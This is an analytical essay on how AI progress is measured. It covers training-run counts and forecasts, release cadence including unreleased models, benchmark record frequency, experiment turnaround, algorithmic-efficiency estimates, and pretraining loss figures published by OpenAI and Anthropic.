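Counting only the training runs above a compute threshold captures expensive runs well, including failures that never reach the public, but misses nearly all the research. Deployed models are the easiest to count from outside, though their number depends heavily on product strategy. A count of all experiments reflects the research most closely, but only the laboratory can make that count, and it can raise the total by splitting one long experiment into ten short ones. A laboratory could make its count more informative by reporting the number of runs in each tenfold range of compute, so that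 the small runs don't obscure the large ones.

Public databases list models rather than training runs, and their entry rules differ. Epoch AI calls a model "large-scale" if its training took at least 10²³ FLOP, and "frontier" if it was among the top ten by training compute when it was released. A separate list of notable models uses criteria such as citations, cost and number of users. The choice of list can greatly affect the count. For 2020, Epoch AI's large-scale data has 11 models above 10²³ FLOP, while *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) used the notable list and found two. The entry criteria may not explain the whole difference, because 10²³ FLOP was close to the frontier in 2020 and a model of that size would usually have been notable. Later additions and revised compute estimates could also contribute.

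### How many models will pass 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP

Kumar and Manning forecast how many released models would exceed several training-compute thresholds up to 2028, to estimate how many would come under rules such as the EU's. They began with the compute available for all AI work and assumed that it would grow about 4.1-fold a year. This is a weighted average of two estimates, with three-quarters of the weight on 3.4-fold, from a detailed analysis of chip supply and use, and the rest on 6.3-fold, from the growth of training compute between 2017 and 2023. They then assigned 40% of the total compute to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028.

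The next step was to divide the training compute among models of different sizes. In the data for 2017 to 2023, each tenfold step up in model size received roughly ten times as much compute in total. In 2023, about 90% went to models within a factor of ten of the largest, Google's Gemini Ultra. The largest model's share of the year's training compute also had to be assumed, and was drawn from a range of 5% to 50%. The simulation then added random models within each size range until the compute ran out. This was repeated 1,000 times, and the reported results are the median and a 90% interval.

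| Cumulative number of released models by year-end | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10²⁵ FLOP, median | 23 | 45 | 77 | 117 | 165 |
| 90% interval | 18–27 | 32–64 | 51–119 | 76–201 | 103–306 |
| Above 10²⁶ FLOP, median | 0 | 7 | 24 | 47 | 81 |
| 90% interval | 0 | 3–11 | 12–38 | 27–81 | 45–148 |

The 40% share seems high compared with the estimate that final training runs took only about 7% of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024. But an error in the level of the share matters less than an error in its trend, because training compute grows at the same rate as total compute if the share is constant. The forecast's starting point was also about right. Its median for 2024 was 23 models above 10²⁵ FLOP, and Epoch AI's data had 24.

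Kumar and Manning also checked their model against 2020 to 2023, and its 90% intervals contained every observed count. They consider this strong evidence, but it is weaker than that because they had taken the model's parameters from the same years and some of the intervals were wide. For example, the interval for the number of AI models above 10²³ FLOP by 2023 was 36 to 128, and the observed count was 54.

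Later counts allow an early check of these forecasts. By mid-April 2025, Epoch AI counted 30 models above 10²⁵ FLOP, six of them released in the previous two months. If those six were the only ones released since January, continuing at that rate would bring the total to about 45 by December, matching the median forecast. At the faster rate of six every two months, the total would be about 55, still well within the forecast interval. Only two models had passed 10²⁶ FLOP by April 2025, compared with a forecast of three to eleven by December.

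The forecasts for the end of 2026 are harder to test because outside estimates of closed models' training compute could be wrong by a factor of two or more. A model estimated at close to 10²⁶ FLOP could therefore be above or below that threshold. GPT-5 probably had a smaller final training run than GPT-4.5, which goes against the forecasts' logic because it suggests that a laboratory's newest flagship isn't always its largest run.

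Epoch AI also projects that the number of models above 10²⁶ FLOP will grow from a few in 2025 to more than 200 by 2030. If Kumar and Manning's median continued beyond 2028 with gradually slowing growth, it would reach a little under 200 in 2030, so the two forecasts roughly agree. They aren't fully independent, since both draw on Epoch AI's record of past models.

That record has a weakness when used to compare inputs with outputs. To find models above 10²⁵ FLOP, Epoch AI first reviewed releases from companies known to have enough chips, such as Google, OpenAI and ByteDance. For lesser-known developers, it searched benchmark results for models that scored at least as well as the weaker models known to be above the threshold. This is a reasonable way to find candidates, but it could miss a large run that produced a disappointing model. The remaining data would then make compute look like a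 better predictor of benchmark scores than it is.

The steep rise in the totals also doesn't mean that laboratories train large models more often, because a fixed threshold becomes easier to pass every year as compute grows. Kumar and Manning also counted which of the same simulated models were within a factor of ten of the largest one to date. The median forecast for that count stays between 14 and 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028.

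### Four dates in the life of a model

Iteration cadence is the time between the same event in successive models. Useful events are the start of training, the end of training, the first internal use and the release. The interval between starts shows how often a laboratory commits a large part of its chips, and the interval between ends shows how often it has a new model to work with. A model can help build its successor from its first internal use, and outsiders can test it from its release. An analyst has to use the same event throughout, because the time from the end of one model's training to the release of the next also includes the delay between the second model's training and its release.

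Release dates are the only ones that outsiders usually have, and they can be misleading in several ways. The simplest is a change in the delay between the end of training and release:

time between releases = time between ends of training + change in the delay

Suppose a laboratory finishes a model every four months, and safety testing takes two months for the first, three for the second and four for the third. The releases come five months apart, so the laboratory seems to have slowed by a fifth, although it still finishes a model every four months. If testing time later shrinks, the laboratory will appear to speed up.

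Anthropic's models of 2026 are an extreme case because the delay had no end in sight. METR worked with the company's internal data from 12 August to 29 October, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), and published METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) a week later. The Indian Express lists the unreleased models by the codenames that METR received:

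| Codename | End of the training run, 2026 | Released by early November |
|---|---|---|
| Model 2 | July | No |
| Model 3 | August–September | No |
| Model 4 | September–October | No |

If each model was finished in the middle of its period, Anthropic finished a large model about every five and a half weeks. The dates are so coarse that the true average could be anywhere from about two weeks to two months. A measure based on releases would count none of the three models. Anthropic released other models around that time, including Opus 5.5, so a release calendar would have shown regular progress but not the company's most advanced work.

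Models completed five or six weeks apart may each have taken longer than that to train, because runs can overlap. If each run lasted three months, Anthropic would have had two or three under way at once. The three models may also differ in size or purpose rather than being successive generations. To turn these dates into a cadence, an outsider would need to know when each run started, how much compute it used, and whether "completed" includes reinforcement learning.

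Leaving out unreleased models can change the measured pace too. The technical document for Anthropic's Haiku 5.5 had reported a 1.7-fold acceleration in benchmark scores, while METR arrived at 1.9. Infobae explains that METR's figure is higher because it includes new models that Anthropic had not released. The difference is small compared with METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8, but the added models are the newest, and the end of a series strongly influences any estimate of recent acceleration. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks the released models alone could still fit a single jump with no lasting change of pace, but that the internal models rule this out.

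An analyst who adds unreleased models to recent years should add them to earlier years too. Otherwise, part of the measured acceleration could come from better coverage. METR's data partly do this, since they include a 2022 model that Anthropic never released.

Even a model's release date can be ambiguous. Anthropic announced in April 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview could find software vulnerabilities on its own, and partner organisations were using the model before the public could. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that 21 notable organisations disclosed around 1,500 serious vulnerabilities in June, more than 3.5 times the monthly record before Mythos. The partners' first use is the better date for studying effects like these, but a study of how fast ordinary customers get new models should use the public release. A database needs to record both dates to support both kinds of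 study.

### More frequent records, smaller gains

Suppose an analyst does have reliable dates. A faster cadence still produces faster progress only if each step brings about as much improvement as before:

pace = steps per year × gain per step

This is an identity, so it holds for any data as long as the steps and gains refer to the same models. The Epoch Capabilities Index is a convenient example because it records which model led at any time. GPT-4 led for about a year after its release in March 2023. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the lead changed 17 times between February 2024, when Claude 3 Opus took it, and the summer of 2026, and the median time in the lead was about seven weeks.

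Epoch AI's table of record holders makes it possible to compare two periods, one from GPT-4 to o1 and the other from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 Pro:

| | GPT-4 to o1 | GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| New records | 7 | 10 |
| Length in days | 644 | 259 |
| Total gain in ECI points | 16.9 | 11.3 |
| Records per year | 4.0 | 14.1 |
| Gain per record | 2.4 | 1.1 |
| Pace in points per year | 9.6 | 15.9 |

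Records came about 3.5 times as often in the later period, but the average gain per record fell by more than half, so the pace rose by a factor of only about 1.7. Counting records alone would have overestimated the speed-up by a factor of two.

Part of the 3.5-fold rise in frequency comes from how companies package their models. A developer may launch a standard version and a stronger one on the same day, and both can beat the old record. If we count the dates on which new records appeared instead, each period has six, and the frequency rises by a factor of only about 2.5. The gain per step becomes 2.8 points in the earlier period and 1.9 in the later one, and the pace stays at 9.6 and 15.9.

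The choice of starting point matters just as much. The earlier period includes the year in which GPT-4 held the record, so all seven of the period's new records came in roughly its last ten months. If the count starts with Claude 3 Opus instead, six records follow in about ten months, or roughly seven a year. Compared with that rate, records in the later period came only about twice as often.

Epoch AI's scores for the months in between show even more clearly that records can become much more frequent without a matching rise in pace. From o1-mini in September 2024 to o3 in April 2025, the record rose from 136.6 to 147.1 in three steps over 216 days. Records came at a rate of about five a year, yet the score rose at 17.6 points a year, slightly faster than in the GPT-5 period, which had 14 records a year. The stretch is short and o1-mini's score is uncertain by several points, so the two paces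 may well be equal. Epoch AI itself fits a straight line of 14 points a year to the frontier since September 2024.

Some of the later records are probably due to measurement error. Epoch AI's 90% intervals for o1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 extend about one to three points on either side of the score, while the average record is only 1.1 points above the last. Chance records become more common as more models score close to the top. The total gain over a period is less sensitive to these errors because it depends on only two scores.

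All these figures describe the cadence of the whole field, not of any one laboratory. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro took the record on 31 March 2025, and OpenAI's o3 took it 16 days later, but neither model was developed in 16 days. OpenAI's own record-setting models in that table came 96 and 120 days apart. If two laboratories with closely matched models each release one every four months, and their schedules are two months apart, the record changes every two months. If a third laboratory catches up, the record changes more often still, even though no laboratory is working faster. Frequent changes of leader can therefore be a sign of closer competition.

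To measure one laboratory's cadence, an analyst would count only that laboratory's models and treat each product line separately, because a small, cheap model that follows a large one isn't the next step in the same series. This often leaves only three or four data points a year, so one delayed launch can change the average considerably.

### Experiment throughput and turnaround time

Most steps towards a better model happen long before a large run. Experiment throughput is the number of experiments a laboratory completes in a given time. Turnaround time is how long one experiment takes from the decision to try it until researchers have a usable result. This includes writing the code, waiting for chips, training the model and analysing the outcome. Little's law, a general result about queues, connects the two when the system is steady:

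experiments in progress = throughput × turnaround time

A laboratory that runs 200 experiments at a time, each taking ten days, completes 20 a day. If it cuts the time per experiment to five days and still runs 200 at a time, it completes 40 a day.

Both the number of training runs and the turnaround time per run are necessary because they affect research differently. More chips let a team test many ideas at once, which raises the number of runs. But when each idea depends on the previous result, turnaround time limits progress. A researcher can complete about 36 rounds of trial and correction in a year if each experiment takes ten days, and about 73 if each takes five.

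Together, the two numbers can also reveal a bottleneck. Suppose the chips can handle 20 experiments a day, and AI coding tools allow researchers to submit 30 a day instead of 20. The queue grows by ten a day. After a month, 300 experiments are waiting and a new one waits 15 days to start. Researchers write code faster, but throughput hasn't changed and turnaround has gone from 10 days to 25. Only more chips, smaller experiments or a better choice of which ones to run would help.

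Experiment turnaround and throughput may be the earliest signals of a change in pace because experiments come before the large training run and the release. If a laboratory halves its turnaround time in January, it might settle on a better design by April, finish the large run in August and release the model in November. Turnaround data would show the change about ten months before any public benchmark could. But faster turnaround may not lead to faster progress. The additional experiments might be trivial, earlier teams might already have found the easy improvements, and gains in small models don't always carry over to large ones. A laboratory could also shorten its average turnaround by running smaller experiments, so throughput figures mean little without the typical compute per experiment and, ideally, the share of experiments that changed the design of the next model.

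Hardly any data on the number of experiments or their turnaround time are public. METR had unusually deep access to Anthropic, and thezvi reproduces METR's summary of the data it received. The summary lists training compute, algorithmic efficiency, staff numbers, lines of code, pull requests (proposed changes to shared code) and spending on AI agents, but neither of these measures. METR may still have seen them, since Anthropic redacted the detailed description of the data. Pull requests are the closest substitute on the list, but they count changes to software, and one change could lead to a hundred experiments or none.

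Laboratories could produce the figures with little extra work, because the software that assigns jobs to chips normally records when someone submits a job, when it starts and when it ends. These timestamps cover the waiting and training parts of turnaround, but not the time people spend writing code and interpreting results. If Dean and Larsen's proposed compute database included the timestamps, a laboratory could publish its median turnaround relative to a base quarter without revealing what any experiment was about.

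## Adjusting compute for better algorithms

OpenAI used about as much compute to train its small open model gpt-oss-20b in 2025 as it had used for GPT-3 five years earlier. The newer model does much better on MMLU, so training compute alone understates the progress between them. Researchers keep finding better training methods and better data, which reduces the compute needed to reach the same performance. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) uses this example to estimate that this requirement falls by a factor of two to five each year.

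Algorithmic efficiency measures that saving. If an old method needs 10²⁴ FLOP to reach some level of performance and a new one needs 2.5 × 10²³, efficiency has risen fourfold. Despite the name, the measure usually includes gains from better data. In the earlier formula for effective compute, E = A × K, A is the gain since a base year.

In an early example, Hernandez and Brown (2020) estimated in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* that effective compute in the largest AI experiments grew 7.5 million-fold between 2012 and 2018. This estimate combines a 300,000-fold increase in compute with a 25-fold gain in algorithmic efficiency.

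### Holding performance fixed

The simplest way to estimate efficiency is to pick a level of performance and track how much compute training takes to reach it. Hernandez and Brown picked the accuracy of AlexNet, the leading image classifier of 2012. They trained later designs from scratch and recorded how much compute each had used when it matched AlexNet. By 2019 the best design needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet, so efficiency had doubled about every 16 months. That design made 22 times fewer passes through the training images, and each pass took half the compute.

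Even this clean experiment depends on a debatable baseline. AlexNet trained for 90 passes over its data but had nearly reached its final accuracy after 62. If its developers had stopped there, the gain would have been 30-fold instead of 44-fold.

A researcher at MIRI, a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced AI, applied the same idea to language models from 2023 to 2025 in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). The researcher combined Epoch AI's compute estimates with scores from an index of several benchmarks. For each level of the index, the researcher fitted a line through the models that had reached it with less compute than any earlier model. The median across levels was a 16-fold reduction per year in the compute needed, and a weighted average gave about 60-fold.

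Some levels had only a handful of models, and one of them gave a saving of 30,000-fold a year. Comparing GPT-5 with xAI's Grok 4 shows how such numbers arise. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and roughly matched it with a fifth of the training compute. If that fivefold saving recurred every month, it would reach 244 million-fold in a year, but nobody thinks methods improved that fast. Grok 4 had used a lot of compute for what it could do. Epoch AI reports the MIRI researcher's overall estimate as 20-fold a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

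Anson Ho of Epoch AI points out in *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* that the choice of level can also change the estimated halving time for image classifiers by a factor of ten.

### A scaling law with a time term

A statistical model can use all the data at once, without a fixed level. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, started from a scaling law, a formula that predicts a model's loss (its average prediction error) from its size and its data:

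loss = L₀ + p / Nᵅ + q / Dᵝ

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, L₀ is the error that would remain however large N and D became, and the other symbols are constants. The researchers then treat the effective values of N and D as growing exponentially over time, even when a developer keeps the actual values the same. Since training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, the two growth rates add up to the growth rate of effective compute. For example, if better methods double the value of a parameter every 24 months and the value of a token every 12 months, effective compute doubles every 8 months.

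"Algorithmic Progress in Language Models" estimates how quickly better algorithms reduced the compute needed to reach a given loss. It uses about 230 language models from 2012 to 2023 and each model's loss on Wikipedia articles and an older collection of news text. The compute needed halved about every 8 months, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months. This means it fell by a factor of 2.8 per year, usually rounded to three, with a range of 1.8 to 5.3. The estimate is now mostly of historical interest because it covers only pretraining and its data end in 2023.

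The time term is also the same for all laboratories on any given date, although some have better methods than others, and those with the best methods may also use the most compute. Parker Whitfill, who has worked on the same question, argued that this could bias the estimate substantially in either direction. Ho concedes in Epoch AI's essay that the true growth rate could be as much as nine times slower. A later calculation with updated data gave the same central figure of three but a wider interval, from 1.5 to 64.

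### Efficiency from stitched benchmarks

In their 2025 paper on stitching benchmarks together, Ho and colleagues replaced loss with their capability score, which covers post-training as well. They assumed a straight line between capability and the logarithm of compute:

capability = s × ln(training compute) + b

The slope s measures how much capability rises with compute, and b measures the quality of the methods and data. To separate s from improvements in methods, the researchers compared models of different sizes within each of three Llama generations, since models in a generation share a training recipe. The average slope was 0.168, so a model with ten times the compute gains about 0.39 units of capability. They then calculated b for every model and found that it rose by 0.297 a year among the most capable ones. The compute needed to reach a given capability therefore falls by a factor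 of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year.

The estimate is fragile because s is in the exponent and was estimated from only 12 models. The Llama 2 models alone imply a fourfold saving, and the Llama 3.1 models alone imply a 20-fold one. The intervals for all three generations together range from no saving to a 50-fold one. Ho and colleagues could not explain why Llama 3.1 differs so much.

They also tried several alternatives on the same capability scores:

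| Method | Saving per year | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Slope from Llama models, b of the most capable models | 6× | 1–50× |
| Slope from Llama models, b of the most efficient models | 9× | 3–40× |
| Slope from all models with known compute, b of the most capable models | 2.7× | 1.1–6.5× |
| Compute needed for a fixed capability, as in MIRI's method | 10× | 2–400× |
| Regression of capability on compute and release date | 20× | 7–40× |

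The low figure of 2.7 has a known bias. Newer models tend to have both more compute and better methods, so a slope fitted across all of them counts some of the gains from better methods as gains from compute. This correlation also makes it hard for the regression to separate the two. One paper's results can therefore support anything from about 3-fold to 20-fold, and the narrow ranges in the table reflect only the uncertainty within each estimation method.

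### Catching up, reasoning and data

Some of the disagreement comes from measuring two different kinds of progress. Catch-up progress is the fall in the compute needed to reach a capability that some model already has. Frontier progress is the improvement that better methods bring to the most capable models at a given amount of compute. Catch-up can be faster because followers know that the goal is reachable and can learn from the leader's outputs. DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the teacher's training compute, but it could do so only because the teacher had already been trained.

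Estimates of algorithmic efficiency depend on whether a distilled model's compute includes the training of its teacher. Google's Gemma 3 12B looks more than four times as efficient if its teacher's training is left out. Ho and colleagues excluded models they knew were distilled, but including them only changed the result from sixfold to fivefold. Distillation therefore doesn't obviously explain the high estimates, although developers often don't disclose it.

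Reasoning training accounts for another part. Reasoning models write out their reasoning at length before they answer. Ho and Arden Berg estimated in 2025 that early reasoning models gained as much on some science and mathematics benchmarks as they would have from a tenfold increase in pretraining compute. That made the change about as important as the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. The 2024 study ended before these models appeared, while MIRI's data include them. A tenfold gain spread over two years multiplies each year's rate by 3.2. If the whole gain applied to the models in MIRI's data, removing it would reduce the 16-fold rate to about fivefold.

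Part of that gain comes from shifting compute from training to use. A reasoning model uses far more compute for each answer, which a count of training compute leaves out. Measuring the price of using models gives different rates again. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of a given benchmark score falls 5- to 10-fold a year, partly because of competition and cheaper hardware. Excluding those two factors, it estimates a fall of about threefold a year, which happens to match the rate for pretraining. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* warns against treating such matches as confirmation, because the figures describe different kinds of efficiency.

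Better data may matter more than better algorithms, as Beren (2025) argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026) tested this by training small models on combinations of public training recipes and text collections, with one of each for every year from 2019 to 2025. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, the newest data gave a 12-fold gain in efficiency and the newest recipe a 3.7-fold gain. With both, efficiency rose 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over the six years.

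The combined gain is well short of the 44-fold gain predicted by multiplying the two separate gains, so multiplying individual gains can badly overstate the total. The annual rate is only about half the usual threefold estimate. The models were tiny, and the experiment left out synthetic data, specialist data and all post-training. The experimenters suspect that careful data filtering helps small models more than large ones.

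### Gains that depend on scale

All the annual rates so far assume that a better method saves the same proportion of compute at every size. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training small Transformers and LSTMs, the older design that Transformers replaced. The Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a modest loss, and 29 times less to reach a much lower one. Its advantage grew with compute, whereas most later refinements of the Transformer saved a small, fixed proportion.

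The researchers then extended their curves to 2023 levels of compute and added published estimates for changes they hadn't tested. This gave a total gain of 3,360-fold since 2012, or about 2.1-fold a year. Most of it comes from two changes whose benefits grow with scale. Moving from LSTMs to Transformers gave a 352-fold gain, and dividing compute better between model size and data gave 3.7-fold. Because the gains multiply, their shares are best measured on a logarithmic scale, where these two make up 88% of the total.

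A measured rate of efficiency growth therefore depends on the reference method. If developers adopted the Transformer once and never improved it, but trained larger models every year, their efficiency would rise every year relative to an LSTM and stay flat relative to the first Transformer, even though nobody had invented anything new. In a numerical example from Gundlach and colleagues, the efficiency of mixture-of-experts models grows by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs and 0% relative to ordinary Transformers. Anyone who publishes a rate should name the reference method and the compute at which the comparison applies.

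The estimated efficiency gain also depends on the direction of the comparison. Ho asks whether efficiency is the extra compute that old methods would need to match a new model, or the compute that new methods would save in matching an old one. The two measures agree if savings are the same at every scale, but in the LSTM experiment they could be as far apart as 29-fold and 7.9-fold.

The weak point is the extrapolation. The largest models in the experiments had fewer than 30 million parameters, and the LSTM curves have to be extrapolated across about five orders of magnitude of compute to reach 2023, so small errors in the slopes greatly change the exact multipliers. A survey described in Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* provides some historical support, since it found that the largest algorithmic advances had needed a lot of compute to develop and validate. But scale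 can't explain all of the progress. Ho observed in February 2026 that capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. He thinks better data explains this more easily.

### What the range does to a growth estimate

Suppose a laboratory's physical training compute grows fivefold a year. The table shows how its effective compute grows at three of the published efficiency rates:

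| Efficiency gain per year | Growth after one year | Growth after two years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5× | 25× |
| 3× | 15× | 225× |
| 6× | 30× | 900× |
| 16× | 80× | 6,400× |

The highest estimate is about five times the lowest efficiency-adjusted one after a year and 28 times after two. The 10% to 20% uncertainty in the physical compute of an open model like Llama is small by comparison. Ho's best guess is a tenfold efficiency gain per year, including post-training, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. With that interval, if physical compute grows fivefold in a year, effective compute could grow 10-fold to 250-fold.

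The 80-fold figure is also hard to defend as a description of a leading laboratory. It multiplies the growth of physical compute at the frontier by a rate for followers, who can learn from models the frontier laboratory had to build first. The sixfold rate fits better because it tracks the most capable models.

Multiplying the two factors also treats them as independent. If most efficiency gains depend on scale, a laboratory that stopped increasing its compute would also lose much of its efficiency growth, so a limit on compute would slow progress more than the table implies. If the gains come mainly from data, more of them would continue under the limit, provided that finding better data doesn't itself take much compute.

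### Effective compute as a residual

The main objection to effective compute is that it is no longer purely an input metric. Economists face a similar problem with productivity growth, which they calculate by subtracting from output growth whatever additional labor and capital can explain. The remainder includes better technology, but also measurement errors and omitted factors. Algorithmic efficiency is likewise what remains after accounting for compute, which is why Beren considers the term misleading.

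With the formula from stitched benchmarks, the problem becomes exact. An analyst who calculates a model's efficiency from its own score divides out its physical compute, then multiplies by the same physical compute to get effective compute. The two cancel, leaving:

effective compute = e^(capability / s)

Effective compute calculated from benchmark scores is just the score in another unit, so any error in the score becomes an error in effective compute. For example, Ho and colleagues found that models scored 0.12 units higher on benchmarks that developers publicly report than on others, although the difference could be due to chance. If developers had inflated a model's score by that much, its effective compute would appear to double. Showing that effective compute predicts the same scores would also be meaningless, because it was calculated from them.

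An analyst can reduce the problem by applying one average rate of algorithmic progress, such as sixfold a year, to every model. Effective compute then no longer depends on each model's score, but it also can't reflect a sudden improvement in methods, which is what someone looking for an acceleration wants to detect.

Laboratories can improve on estimates from released models by training one series of small models with last year's recipe and another with this year's, then comparing how much compute each needs to reach the same loss on private text. This method uses no public benchmarks, and the result can be ready before the large model exists. Gundlach and colleagues' experiments show that the method works with modest resources.

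Comparing models at a fixed loss is fair only if they were trained on similar text, since a model does better on test text that resembles its training data. Fixed-loss tests are therefore least reliable for improvements in training data, which seemed to be the largest improvements in the Dwarkesh Podcast experiment. The experiment switched to benchmarks for this reason. Loss and benchmarks can also rank models differently. In the same experiment, the GPT-NeoX recipe had a lower loss than the older GPT-2 recipe on one collection of text but did worse on the benchmarks at the largest scale, though noise may explain that.

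Small tests can understate or overstate how much an algorithm will help at full scale. The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM would have looked modest in a small enough trial. Alex Paino, who helped pretrain GPT-4.5, has described many improvements that look good on small models and then fail on large ones. A lab can repeat the comparison at several sizes to see whether the gain grows or shrinks, but testing near full scale takes nearly as much compute as training the real model.

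Fixed-loss tests also miss most of what post-training adds. Reinforcement learning trains a model to complete tasks, which may not necessarily make it better at predicting text. A lab that got most of its gains from reinforcement learning could report almost no change in efficiency at fixed loss while its models improved quickly.

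## Pretraining loss as a measure between inputs and outputs

Fixed-loss tests use the pretraining loss to compare training recipes. A laboratory can also track the loss from one large model to the next. Laboratories normally keep these losses secret, but OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic published some of theirs in November and December 2026.

### From token probabilities to a loss

Before each token of a text, a pretrained model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The loss depends only on the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually followed:

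loss = −(1/n) × Σ ln P(tokenᵢ | all earlier tokens)

Here n is the number of tokens in the test text, P is the probability the model gave the right token, and Σ is the sum over all tokens. A right token adds 0.01 to the sum if the model gave it a probability of 99%, 0.69 at 50% and 4.61 at 1%. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. Dividing nats by 0.693 (the natural logarithm of 2) gives bits.

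Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so log-perplexity is another name for the loss. If a model always spread its probability evenly over ten tokens, including the correct one, its perplexity would be 10 and its loss 2.30. A perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1 and a loss of 0.

Different patterns of prediction can produce the same average loss. A model has a loss of 0.78 if it gives every correct token a probability of 46%, or if it gives 99% to nine correct tokens out of ten and 0.045% to the tenth. Computer code is closer to the second case, because brackets and keywords are easy to predict but the new names programmers choose are hard to predict.

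Pretraining loss resembles an output metric because measuring it requires running a model. But the model doesn't have to solve anything, and the loss describes it before reinforcement learning trains it for tasks, so the measurement is closer to a quality check on a half-finished product. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), calls the loss an excellent research tool, partly because researchers can use it to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining.

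### How compute, data and algorithms enter the loss

The scaling law behind the estimates of algorithmic progress also shows how parameters (N) and training tokens (D) affect the loss:

loss = L₀ + p / Nᵅ + q / Dᵝ

L₀ is the lowest loss any model can reach. The other constants depend on the training recipe. For example, a better model design might lower p, and cleaner data might lower q. Training compute affects the loss through N and D.

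Suppose the floor is 0.50, the two fractions are 0.15 each, and both exponents are 0.3. The loss is then 0.80. Doubling either the parameters or the data lowers it to about 0.77. Better filtering that cuts q by a fifth also lowers it to 0.77, with no additional compute. The loss alone doesn't show which of these changes happened. For tracking progress, though, it has the advantage of reflecting all three, whereas a FLOP count would reflect only the first two.

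Anthropic's recent models suggest that the choice between measuring compute and measuring loss matters in practice. Sam McCandlish, the company's chief architect, said that most Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10²⁶ FLOP in training, and many used far less, according to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 (*Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型*, 2026). A count of runs above 10²⁶ FLOP would leave out these models, including some that advanced the frontier, even though Anthropic's loss kept falling. Kaplan argues that better algorithms have contributed so much that total training compute is now a far worse indicator of capability than loss. Outsiders can't check the FLOP figures.

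### OpenAI's record since GPT-3.5

OpenAI published its pretraining losses on 22 November 2026, in an essay by Jakub Pachocki. They cover 13 models from GPT-3.5 onwards, plus an unreleased one. The losses were measured on code from the company's own codebase, which Hindustan Times describes as a fixed snapshot held out from training. Pachocki chose this test because OpenAI relies on it most to judge its pretraining. He concedes that code would be a poor test of GPT-2 and GPT-3 because of their training data, so the series can't usefully go back much further.

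Pachocki doesn't give the base of the logarithm. Machine-learning software uses natural logarithms by default, so the unit is probably the nat, which would make the figures mean the following:

| Model | Loss | Perplexity | Average probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.7 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.5 | 40% |
| The model that began to solve open mathematics problems | about 0.76 | 2.1 | 47% |
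| Unreleased model, November 2026 | 0.732 | 2.1 | 48% |

The averages are geometric, so a few very bad guesses lower them a lot. If the loss were measured in bits, the first and third probabilities would be 50% and 59% instead of 37% and 47%. Either way, the average probability is about ten percentage points higher for a model that produced new mathematics than for the model behind the first ChatGPT.

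Pachocki argues that pretraining creates a model's abilities and later training mostly draws them out, so a measure of pretraining, such as the loss, should track the main source of progress. He adds that most modern benchmarks would make little sense for GPT-2 or GPT-3, and that GPT-4 largely saturated the benchmarks of their time, whereas the loss still distinguishes between the newest models. The loss also means the same thing whether people or AI systems do the research. Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits based partly on it.

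He names four weaknesses himself:

- Laboratories use different test texts and training data, which makes their losses hard to compare.
- The loss doesn't correspond to any task that people care about.
- It misses advances outside pretraining, above all the written-out reasoning of reasoning models.
- Nobody knows the floor.

The unknown floor affects even a single laboratory's own series. The scaling law shows by how much. With both exponents at 0.3, and with parameters and data growing in proportion, the part of the loss above the floor shrinks by 29% for every tenfold increase in effective compute. The table gives the increase needed for two equal steps in the loss:

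| Assumed floor | From 0.80 to 0.76 | From 0.76 to 0.72 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.4× | 1.4× |
| 0.50 | 2.6× | 3.0× |
| 0.65 | 8× | 20× |

Pachocki expects models to reach 0.68 to 0.70, so he presumably thinks the floor is lower. Even so, a fall of 0.04 could represent a small improvement or a very large one. Progress in the underlying methods may therefore be uneven even when losses fall in a straight line, and it may continue when the curve flattens near the floor.

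### Tokenizers and bits per byte

A tokenizer is the program that cuts text into tokens, and laboratories use different ones. Shorter tokens are easier to predict one at a time, but the model has to predict more of them. The loss per token therefore changes with the tokenizer even if the model predicts the text equally well. Dividing by the length of the tokens removes this effect:

bits per byte = loss in nats / (0.693 × average bytes per token)

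A byte holds one character of ordinary English text or code. If a model has a loss of 0.80 per token and its tokens average 4 bytes, it scores 0.29 bits per byte. An equally good model whose tokens average 3.5 bytes would also score 0.29 bits per byte, but its loss per token would be 0.70. That difference of 0.10 is about as large as the gap between GPT-4's loss and 0.80.

OpenAI's own series may contain a smaller error of this kind. thezvi (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the company changed tokenizers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the published figures may not correct for it. The newer tokenizer has a larger vocabulary, which usually means longer tokens and a higher loss per token. If its tokens were 3% longer on OpenAI's code, GPT-4o's loss of 0.904 would equal 0.878 on the old scale. Loss would then have fallen by about 0.03 since GPT-4,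 whereas the published figures show almost no progress.

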